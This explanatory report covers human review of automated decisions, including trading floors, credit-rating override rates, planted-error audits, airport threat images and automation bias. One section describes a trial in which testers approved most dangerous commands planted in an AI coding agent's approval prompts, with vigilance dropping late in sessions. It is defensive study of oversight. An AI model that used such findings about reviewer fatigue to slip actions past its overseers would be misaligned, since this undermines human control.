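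The closure of a trading floor gives broader evidence on whether people still contribute to automated markets. On 23 March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with a control group. Without floor traders, the gap between buying and selling prices (the spread) widened, which made trading more expensive. Prices also strayed further from the researchers' estimates of their proper level. These pricing errors grew by 2% to 6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (Manne, 2023), an article from Roesch's university.

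The control stocks were listed on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. The comparison removes pandemic effects common to both exchanges, but not those specific to NYSE companies. The researchers also used two partial reopenings to investigate why the floor mattered, and concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on information. Roesch adds that clients can give a floor broker some freedom to act on their behalf.

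Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that one part of the market, the auction that sets each day's closing prices, generally worked better while the trading floor was closed. The exchange publishes estimates of the result in the final minutes before the auction. In the estimates published with five minutes left, volume rose from 56% to 84% of the final volume during the closure, and the gap between the estimated and final prices shrank by about 31%. Both changes reversed when the floor reopened on 26 May.

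Hu and Murphy blame the auction's rules. Floor brokers could enter and change orders after the deadline for everyone else, and other traders couldn't see the effect of those orders for several minutes. The harm therefore came from the brokers' privilege rather than from poor judgement.

The two studies seem to conflict most about the end of the day. In an early version of their paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, Brogaard and colleagues found that floor traders helped most around the opening and closing auctions. But they looked at trading costs, volatility and pricing errors, while Hu and Murphy looked mainly at how well the exchange's estimates predicted the auction's result, so floor brokers could both make trading cheaper and make the auction harder to predict.

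Neither study shows that people should override algorithms more often. Floor brokers handle orders for clients and don't supervise the computers that trade against them, so the closure tested the value of human trading alongside machines. The closure was also a single event during a crisis, and the brokers' work has changed since. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025), written for the exchange, reports that in August 2025 brokers began entering their special closing orders only through outside software that automates the process.

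The laboratory experiment by Asparouhova and colleagues is closer to the question, because its participants controlled the algorithms. The 137 participants traded a stock over 15 periods, mostly in groups of eight. The stock paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents per period, so its expected value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. Prices in such markets often rise far above this value and then crash. In 13 of the 17 sessions, participants could still trade by hand but could also start simple robots that bought or sold at prices the participants chose. In some of these sessions they could stop a robot at any time, while in others they had to let it run until the end of the period.

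Prices were wrong as often and by as much as in the sessions without robots, and early in the game there were more sudden crashes and surges. The researchers had expected robots to bring prices closer to the stock's true value, because people would have to think ahead when choosing one, and had expected the greatest improvement when people couldn't stop their robots. Robot users' average earnings were no different, but participants who traded by hand alongside their robots earned more.

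This suggests that keeping a person active beside an algorithm can be profitable, but the experiment didn't assign people at random to combine the two. Better traders may have been more likely to do both. Trading by hand also includes more than overriding, since a participant might offset a robot's trade or pursue a different opportunity. Apart from chance in the dividends, each group had a fixed total to share, so those who earned more did so at the expense of others. A trading firm might therefore profit from its traders' interventions even if the interventions didn't make the market work better.

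## Deciding whether an override rate is too low

Lending has the best figures on how often people change what a system proposes. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied 37,449 credit ratings that a large US bank gave to business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard proposed each rating on a scale from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager then confirmed or changed it. Managers changed 16,923 ratings, or 45%. Flying and trading have no figures as good, so the table gives the nearest substitutes for those fields.

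| | Lending | Flying | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people count | Ratings or recommendations that staff change | Takeovers from the autopilot, or problems that crews deal with | Soft warnings that traders override, suspended orders that staff release, and emergency stops |
| Denominator | Ratings proposed, or applicants on one side of the cut-off | Flights, hours, or mistakes that observers saw | Warnings, suspended orders or trading days |
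| Best available rate | 45% of ratings at one US bank | No reliable takeover rate, but crews caught 52% of their own mistakes in using the automation | No normal rate, but one Citigroup trader overrode all 646 soft warnings about a basket of orders |
| Who records it | The bank, usually with a reason code | Flight recorders, which don't show why a pilot acted, and observers on sample flights | The firm's own systems, with regulators publishing figures mainly after something goes wrong |
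| Why the raw rate can't be compared | It includes small changes to a grade | It covers only errors in what people told the automation to do | It comes from a single click, which let the algorithm continue |

Ranking the three by these figures would put the Citigroup trader first, for clicking through a list of warnings without reading it.

Even within one bank, the rate depends on what counts as a change. Managers moved 7,349 of the ratings by a single grade, and excluding those lowers the rate from 45% to 26%. Managers could also change the figures that went into the scorecard, for example by revaluing a company's property. Harding and Vasconcelos had no record of those changes, so 45% is probably an underestimate of the managers' influence.

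The final decision can also differ from the system's recommendation without anyone disagreeing with the system. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined nearly 9 million US mortgage applications that lenders had run through government-related underwriting software. Lenders refused applicants more often than the software recommended. Some lenders applied stricter rules of their own, which is a policy override. But a lender might also refuse because it couldn't verify an applicant's income or because the property was worth less than expected. In those cases the software may have been right given the facts it had, and might also have recommended refusal given the new ones. An auditor can check this by rerunning the software with the final facts and counting only the mismatches that remain.

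### What an override rate is made of

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The person reviewing them overrides a share *d* of the wrong decisions (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the correct ones (the false override rate). Wrong decisions that the person overrides make up *e·d* of all decisions. Correct decisions make up 1 − *e* of the total, so those that the person overrides make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Adding the two gives the override rate *r*:

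r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The next table applies this to four imaginary reviewers who each review 10,000 decisions. Each decision has two options, so overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong.

| Reviewer | e | d | f | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Errors left standing | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
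| Attentive | 4% | 50% | 1% | 200 | 96 | 2.96% | 200 | 68% |
| Arbitrary | 4% | 3% | 3% | 12 | 288 | 3% | 388 | 4% |
| Inattentive | 4% | 5% | 0.1% | 20 | About 10 | About 0.3% | 380 | 68% |
| Attentive, with a very good system | 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | About 1 | About 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

The attentive and arbitrary reviewers have almost the same override rate. But counting correct decisions overturned by mistake, the attentive reviewer reduces wrong decisions from 400 to 296, while the arbitrary one increases them to 676. The attentive reviewer with the very good system has the lowest override rate, and only about two decisions in 10,000 are wrong at the end. We therefore can't identify the kind of reviewer from the override rate alone.

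A minimum override rate is therefore a bad target. If a manager told the reviewer of the very good system to override 3% of its decisions, the reviewer would have to make 300 overrides when the system had made only 10 errors. At least 290 of those overrides would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

An auditor has to look for errors among the decisions the reviewer accepted, as well as check whether the overrides were justified. The inattentive reviewer's *d* and *f* are both a tenth of the attentive reviewer's, so the two reviewers' overrides are right equally often. An audit of overrides alone would rate the two the same, although the inattentive reviewer left 380 errors uncorrected and the attentive reviewer left 200.

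The share of overrides that were right shows whether the reviewer is doing more good than harm. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is the case when *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. The bankers in the German savings-bank experiment fell just short of this. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point changes. A doctor who overrides a system to order a cheap extra test can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if the test sometimes finds a serious illness.

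A reviewer should also be more reluctant to override a better system. With an error rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, the reviewer does more harm than good once the false override rate *f* exceeds about 0.09%. The first reviewer's false override rate of 1% would overturn about 100 correct decisions in every 10,000 to catch at most 10 errors. So when a system improves, a good reviewer's override rate should fall both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer is more careful about overriding.

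To measure *f*, a lender has to find out how the high scorers its officers refused would have repaid. Model builders often estimate this, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing, but the answer depends on their assumptions. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides test this more directly by approving a small portion of those applicants anyway and seeing how they perform. This costs money when the officers were right to refuse. The lender should choose the applicants at random, since otherwise it will probably approve the best of them and conclude that its officers were too strict.

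### What a low rate can prove

A low override rate becomes much more informative once someone has estimated the system's error rate independently. The errors that a reviewer catches can't exceed the total number of overrides, so *e·d* can't exceed *r*, and therefore:

d ≤ r / e

The inattentive reviewer overrides about 0.3% of decisions when 4% are wrong. Even if every override were right, this reviewer would have caught only about 7.5% of the errors. If the organisation relies on the reviewer to catch most errors, the auditor can tell that the override rate is too low without examining individual overrides.

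To estimate *e*, an independent team can reassess a random sample of the system's recommendations. The sample must include recommendations that the reviewer overrode, or the team will miss the errors the reviewer caught. If the team finds 20 errors in a sample of 500, it estimates *e* at 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2.6% and 6.1%. Even at the lower end, the inattentive reviewer could have caught at most about 12% of the errors. The conclusion therefore holds despite the uncertainty, but it wouldn't if the team had found two errors in a sample of 50.

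The inequality gives only an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches, so it can show that the share is low but not that it is high. For the arbitrary reviewer, the limit is 75%, while the true detection rate is 3%. Finding the true rate requires directly testing whether people notice errors.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of automated medication alerts. These rates are so high partly because a medication system raises an alert only when it detects a possible problem, so the many prescriptions that trigger no alert aren't counted. A credit model, by contrast, makes a recommendation on every application. If 90% of alerts are useless, a careful doctor who dismisses 95% of the useless alerts and 10% of the useful ones will have an override rate of 86.5%, the same as a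 colleague who dismisses that share of all alerts without reading them.

*Learning from Disagreement* argues that designers should use these overrides to train the system instead of treating them as failures, because each one shows what an expert preferred for a particular patient. That is reasonable for the careful doctor's overrides, but the colleague's would teach the system only which alerts happened to appear. Designers would therefore need to know which kind of doctor they were learning from.

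### A bound based on the model's accuracy

An assessor often has no independent estimate of how many decisions are wrong. For credit ratings, Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, proposes deriving one from how well the model separates good borrowers from bad. Most banks monitor the override rates of their models for larger borrowers and act if the rate passes a limit, but Tasche observes that it isn't obvious whether that limit should be 10% or 40%. A weak model needs more corrections than a strong one, so the limit should depend on the model.

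If experts changed every wrong rating and left every correct one alone, the override rate would equal the model's error rate. But it is hard to tell which ratings are wrong, because rating agencies sometimes disagree about the same company, and a default soon after a top rating may just be bad luck. Tasche therefore compares the model with a hypothetical perfect model that correctly predicts who will default within the year.

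He first sorts the model's grades into two groups. A grade is "risky" if the share of defaulting borrowers who receive it is larger than the share of surviving borrowers who do, and otherwise it is "safe". The model makes an error when a borrower with a safe grade defaults or one with a risky grade survives. If *p* is the share of all borrowers who default, the *natural error rate* is:

natural error rate = p × (share of defaulters with a safe grade) + (1 − p) × (share of survivors with a risky grade)

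A bank can calculate this before anyone defaults, using the number of borrowers in each grade and the default probability the model assigns to that grade.

Tasche also gives a shortcut that needs only the model's *accuracy ratio* (AR). Suppose we pick one defaulter and one survivor at random. The accuracy ratio is the probability that the survivor has the better score minus the probability that the defaulter does. It is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then:

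natural error rate = Φ( −Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) / 2) / √2 )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. For a model with an accuracy ratio of 0.8, (0.8 + 1) / 2 is 0.9, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Dividing by √2 gives 0.91, and Φ(−0.91) gives a natural error rate of about 18%. The rate would be 32% for an accuracy ratio of 0.5 and 12% for one of 0.9.

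Suppose the model with an accuracy ratio of 0.8 rates 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 will default. It gives a safe grade to about 9 of the 50 and a risky grade to about 173 of the other 950, so it misgrades about 182 borrowers, or 18%. Experts who corrected every error would mostly upgrade borrowers who looked risky but would not default. In practice, experts can recognise only the clearest errors, so Tasche treats 18% as an upper bound on the override rate instead of a target.

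Tasche's bound on the override rate has a serious limitation for an assessor worried about a low rate. Tasche argues that a rate above the bound shows that something is wrong, because either the experts are changing correct ratings or the model is weaker than the bank believed. But a rate below it could mean either that the experts overlooked errors or that the model is better than expected. He recommends having someone, such as the internal auditors, confirm that staff followed the override procedure, and only then considering whether the model is better than expected.

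The bound also assumes that the model's default probabilities are correct on average. Otherwise, experts will override ratings to correct a general bias that the bank could remove by recalibrating the model. The assumption of bell curves matters less. In an example with 17 grades and a different distribution, Tasche found that an accuracy ratio of 0.8 gave a natural error rate of 20% when 1% of borrowers defaulted and 15% when 10% did, fairly close to the 18% from the shortcut.

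The assumption about costs matters more. Tasche's rule for sorting the grades weights the two kinds of error in inverse proportion to the size of each group, so with 50 defaulters and 950 survivors, missing one defaulter counts as much as wrongly classing 19 survivors as risky. He reasonably justifies this by comparing the loss from a default with the interest lost by refusing a good borrower. But a bank that called all 1,000 borrowers safe would make only 50 errors, not 182, so the 18% partly reflects the extra weight given to missed defaults.

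The definition also counts some correct risk estimates as errors. If the model correctly gives a company a 10% chance of default and classes it as risky, the company will probably survive and count as one of the model's mistakes. An expert could have corrected that rating only by guessing, which is another reason a careful expert's override rate should be well below the bound.

Finally, the bound covers only changes between safe and risky grades, so a bank can stay within it even when its staff change almost half of all ratings. Managers at the US bank changed 45% of ratings. If all those changes counted, the shortcut would allow that rate only for a model with an accuracy ratio below about 0.14, hardly better than chance. But many of the changes were between neighbouring grades. If the line between safe and risky lay between grades 9 and 10, for example, managers moved only 16% of ratings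 across it, which is within the 18% allowed for an accuracy ratio of 0.8. Harding and Vasconcelos don't give the bank's dividing line or the scorecard's accuracy ratio, so this is only an illustration.

Tasche also suggests looking at the direction of overrides. At the US bank, 62% of the changes made the borrower look riskier. In his framework, this could mean that the model underestimates the risk of default. Harding and Vasconcelos's explanation is that the bank judges these managers by how much risk it takes on, while other staff bring in the business. Checking whether borrowers default more often than the scorecard predicted is the way to choose between the two explanations.

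If a bank has data on enough defaults, it can also calculate the accuracy ratio twice, once with the model's proposed ratings and once with the final ratings. If the ratio is significantly lower after the overrides, the experts are making the ratings worse. Harding and Vasconcelos didn't try to judge whether the model's ratings or the experts' were right, because the US bank's data contained only 359 defaults and lenders often renegotiate business loans before a default occurs.

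### Trends as the system changes

Changes in an override rate are often more informative than its level. If a system's error rate changes while *d* and *f* stay the same, the override rate changes by (*d* − *f*) times as much. If the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the attentive reviewer's override rate will rise from 2.96% to 4.92%, while the arbitrary reviewer's will stay at 3% because those overrides are unrelated to errors. The inattentive reviewer's rate will rise only from about 0.3% to 0.5%, which would be hard to notice in a small office.

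Credit models become less accurate as the economy and the applicants change, so lenders can check whether the override rate changes as a model gets worse. According to the FDIC, banks detect this decline with measures such as the population stability index, which compares current applicants with those used to build the model. An auditor can plot the override rate beside such a measure. If the model has been getting worse for two years and the override rate hasn't changed, the loan officers probably aren't noticing its mistakes.

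The log also needs to show which version of the system made each recommendation, because a fall in overrides after an update may just mean that the new version is better. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, includes the version, the reviewer's role, the level of risk and a reason for each override. It also separates overrides that improve only how the agent's decision is expressed from those that replace the decision. If staff at a claims office mostly reword letters, the override rate may be high even if they never disagree with the agent about who gets paid.

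Even with good records, a trend can have more than one possible cause. Harding and Vasconcelos trained a separate model to predict the managers' final ratings, and its accuracy rose from 91.2% for ratings made in 2010 to 96.4% for those made in 2018. They suggest that managers were using less discretion, perhaps because the scorecard had improved or because managers had come to rely on it more, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Managers may not even have followed the scorecard more often, since a manager who always corrects the same omission is also perfectly predictable. The model's accuracy also rose by about the same amount when the researchers left out the scorecard's rating.

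### Differences between reviewers

When an organisation assigns cases at random, all its reviewers face about the same share of errors, so large differences in their override rates must come from the reviewers. Some variation is chance. If several reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and the underlying override rate is 3%, most will record between 19 and 41 overrides. A reviewer who records 2, or 90, is worth investigating. *Question & Answer*, from the trade publication BankersOnline, advises lenders to break overrides down by branch and by officer, partly to find anyone who is convinced they know better than the score.

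A person who overrides an automated system may be right to do so. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which only some of the judges made better decisions than the algorithm. An average override rate would not show which judges' overrides helped and which did harm, and an order to override less would restrain both groups equally.

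Apparent differences between people can easily be due to chance. Harding and Vasconcelos report that the bank's managers differed in how hard their ratings were to predict, but their evidence is weak. Only 14 of the 328 differed from the average at the 5% significance level, and about 16 would do so by chance alone. The finding also concerns predictability, not how often each manager changed a rating.

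Similar rates aren't necessarily reassuring either. If nobody in the office reads the files, everyone's rate will be close to zero.

### Where the overrides fall

An attentive reviewer's overrides should be more common where the system is more likely to be wrong, such as close to the cut-off or in files with missing information. An arbitrary reviewer's will be spread evenly. To check this, an auditor needs a rate for each kind of case, because a simple count can give the wrong impression. Most of the changes at the US bank were to ratings in the middle of the scale, as Harding and Vasconcelos point out, but most of the borrowers were there too. Their figures give these rates:

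| Scorecard's rating | Ratings proposed | Changed by managers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 (safest) | 983 | 638 | 65% |
| 6 to 12 | 30,272 | 12,411 | 41% |
| 13 to 15 (riskiest) | 6,194 | 3,874 | 63% |

Managers were more likely to change a rating at either end of the scale than one in the middle. The scorecard may have been less reliable for unusual companies, or managers may have been reluctant to leave any company with an extreme rating. Deciding between these explanations would take data on which companies later got into trouble.

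A system can be confident and badly wrong, so its uncertain cases are also only a rough guide to its mistakes. The Allegheny County glitch let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare overrides with known errors. They found that call workers overrode the system more often when its score was badly wrong.

Overrides can also cluster for bad reasons. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which a convicted person's race, age, marital status and employment helped predict whether a judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. But such differences can shrink when an auditor compares similar cases. In the mortgage data, lenders refused Black applicants 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap shrank to 4.3 points when Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the software's recommendation, and to 2 points when they added details such as credit score, debts and the size of the loan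 relative to the property's value. They argue that even the remaining 2 points partly reflect risks missing from their data.

### Time spent on each decision

Workload alone can show that careful review is impossible. A full-time reviewer who works 1,700 hours a year has about ten minutes per file if there are 10,000 files a year, but only about one minute if there are 100,000. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer with 100,000 files can check at most about a fifth of them.

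Timestamps let an auditor examine individual decisions. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of cases within five seconds, and reading a file takes at least a minute. Unless the system's errors are concentrated in the other 20%, the reviewer can catch at most about a fifth of them by reading the files. A few errors may be obvious at a glance, so the auditor should first find out what the reviewer can see on the screen without opening the file.

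The auditor should time accepted cases separately from overrides, because an override usually requires a written reason and so takes longer no matter how carefully the person read the file. The measure must also include only the time a person spent on the case. The FDIC lists application processing time among the figures that banks monitor, but this runs from when the application arrives until the applicant hears the decision, and the file may be in a queue for nearly all of that time.

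A long review time is weaker evidence than a short one, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. Comparing easy files with difficult ones helps. A reviewer who reads the files will normally take longer over a complicated company with three years of losses than over a simple renewal, so one who accepts both in about the same time probably isn't giving them much attention.

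## Testing whether people notice errors

To measure a reviewer's detection rate, an assessor needs cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The glitch in Allegheny County produced such cases by accident. An assessor can also create them with a *planted-error test*, in which somebody inserts a harmless error into normal work and records whether the reviewer catches it.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, but offices that review automated decisions rarely have to run such tests. *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's (ICO) guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. The guidance presents this only as an option for organisations to consider and doesn't explain how to do it.

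### How to run the test

The assessor should start with errors that would do real harm and that the reviewer is supposed to catch. A bank could plant a loan application in which the system has read an income of £3,000 a month as £30,000. The reviewer must be able to spot the error from the information normally on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are accessible from whether the person can detect them. If the payslip isn't in the file, missing the error isn't evidence that the reviewer was careless.

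Experts should check the planted errors before the test. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong scores in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They altered 34 scores but discarded 8, either because experts didn't agree on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The errors should also vary in kind and difficulty. Two tests of AI systems that review scientific papers are useful models, although neither tested human reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors and included clean copies of each paper to measure false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. People may find omissions just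 as hard, so an assessor should remove some documents as well as falsify some figures.

A planted error must do no harm even if the reviewer approves it. The safest arrangement is to intercept each planted case after the reviewer makes a decision and before it takes effect. Someone outside the test should keep a list of the planted cases and check that none has been acted on.

Planted errors should arrive through the usual queue and be rare. If one file in ten contains an obvious mistake, reviewers will soon realise that somebody is testing them. At one planted error per 100 files, a reviewer who handles 10,000 files a year will see about two errors a week.

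The assessor then records the detection rate and the false override rate. The assessor can measure the false override rate on ordinary cases, but somebody has to re-examine the ones the reviewer objected to, since some of those objections will be correct. The assessor should plant the errors at random times over several weeks, so that some arrive late in a shift or after a long run of cases with nothing wrong.

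### How many errors to plant

If a reviewer catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

A reviewer who catches 50 out of 100 errors has a detection rate of 50%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin requires testing with four times as many errors.

The formula doesn't work if the reviewer catches nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true detection rate is *p*, the chance of missing all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the true rate is probably no higher than that. For example, a reviewer who catches none of 30 errors could still have a detection rate of up to 10%. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who catches all 30 could still be missing up to 10% of errors.

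| Errors planted | Margin if the reviewer catches about half | Highest plausible detection rate if the reviewer catches none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 15% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.75% |

These figures assume that each result is independent. An assessor who gives 20 planted errors to each of five people learns something about those five, but little about the other 200 people in the department. Giving one planted error to each of 100 people produces a good estimate of the department's average, but almost no information about any individual.

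### A trial with 1,053 testers

The AI developer Anthropic used the one-error-per-person design to test approval prompts, in which its coding agent Claude Code asks a person for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the trial. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

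Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that can replace the prompts, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
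|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Neither the testers nor auto mode stopped 110 of the commands. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might catch more of what auto mode misses if it left them with fewer prompts to read, but the trial didn't test this.

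Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. The drop may mean that people stop reading after many harmless prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the swap was timed at random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group, but even if only 100 got the command late, the plausible range for their 5% would be about 2% to 11%, still below 17%.

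With so many testers, the overall 13.6% has a margin of error of only about 2 points either way. How well it applies to other people is much less certain. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose company's database is at risk, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. If real developers caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

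Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Auto mode's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so "clearly dangerous" commands may be the kind it handles best. It helps that the vendor recorded the testers' answers, but the trial would have been better if an outsider had also chosen the commands.

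The most important missing figure is how often the testers and auto mode stopped safe commands. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and a check that blocked everything would have caught them all. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused safe prompts at a similar rate, they were paying only a little attention.

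The trial is strong evidence that a buyer shouldn't rely on approval prompts alone to stop dangerous commands, especially in long sessions. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of auto mode's advantage.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Their X-ray software adds stored images of guns, knives or bombs to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image, in case there is also a real threat.

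*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million false threats. It first examines how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. A screener's score over a short period depends partly on luck, because some false threats are much harder to spot than others. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. In the earlier years, about 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as whether to retrain someone, need at least 0.8.

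Measuring differences between screeners became harder as their scores rose towards 90% and above, because the scores varied less. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images per screener, and 82% of the screeners hadn't seen that many. The higher scores may reflect better detection, but the screeners may also have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

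Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on false threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the false threats also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who finds 90% of false threats shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real ones.

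One reason is that many of the images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample, and 24% of the images had visible flaws from the editing. An office that plants errors to test its reviewers should expect a similar problem. The test may show which reviewers are better, or whether they are improving, but overstate the share of real errors they catch.

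### Wrong advice from a machine

Experiments that give people deliberately wrong machine advice resemble the job of reviewing automated decisions more closely than baggage screening does, because a screener looks for threats without first being given an answer.

In the teaching-video study, 12 experts scored videos from 1 to 5, then saw the AI system's scores and said how far they agreed. The researchers had warned them that the system could be wrong, but not that some wrong scores had been planted. The experts rejected 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of planted scores 2 points away from the system's original score and 55% of those 4 points away, the full width of the scale. Judging a video is partly a matter of taste, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately, so some of the misses may have been differences of opinion.

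Dong and colleagues also found that experts who disagreed with a planted score often left their own scores unchanged. They present this as a gap between noticing an error and acting on it, but the experts had already given their own scores, so keeping them was a reasonable way to reject the machine's. The gap does exist in other settings. The airline pilots, for example, noticed the faulty airspeed readings but still set off stall warnings. An assessor should therefore record both whether people notice a planted error and what they do about it.

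Doctors can follow wrong AI advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

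Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did. Some doctors may never have seen the planted errors, so the trial measures the harm from offering bad advice rather than how often doctors notice it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) compared people who classified images with and without advice from a simulated AI. Participants classified each image by its mix of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without the AI got 4% of those images wrong, while people with it got 35% wrong. Warning them about AI errors reduced this only to 32%. The wrong advice made people fail at a task they could otherwise do easily, so a reviewer's skill at the underlying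 work is a poor guide to how well they will catch a machine's mistakes.

Experience can help people notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with 27 radiologists. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

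### Why people miss rare errors

All these experiments had a much higher error rate than a good system would have. The planted errors affected 28% of the scores in the teaching-video study, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the fictional patients. People could catch a smaller share of errors in real use, because they are more likely to miss things that are rare.

Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Studies have found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers.

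Asking more people, the usual remedy, may not overcome this effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because a majority is usually wrong when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. An organisation that adds a second reviewer to catch rare errors should therefore let either reviewer stop the decision.

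Planting errors makes them less rare, which can change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform, where a third of the images had known answers and people received feedback on them. In every condition, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the known-answer images to 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

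Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained a T helped them find more of the real Ts, with almost no increase in false alarms. But when the students looked for two different letters, the extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those displays. A bank that keeps planting false incomes may therefore train its staff to find false incomes but not forged identity papers.

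Planted targets don't always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting them was no better than having two people screen each image. Frequent planting may make people temporarily more alert, so an assessor who only wants to measure their normal attentiveness should plant few errors. A manager who wants to keep people alert can plant errors permanently, but should then treat the planting as part of the control and expect performance to fall if it stops.

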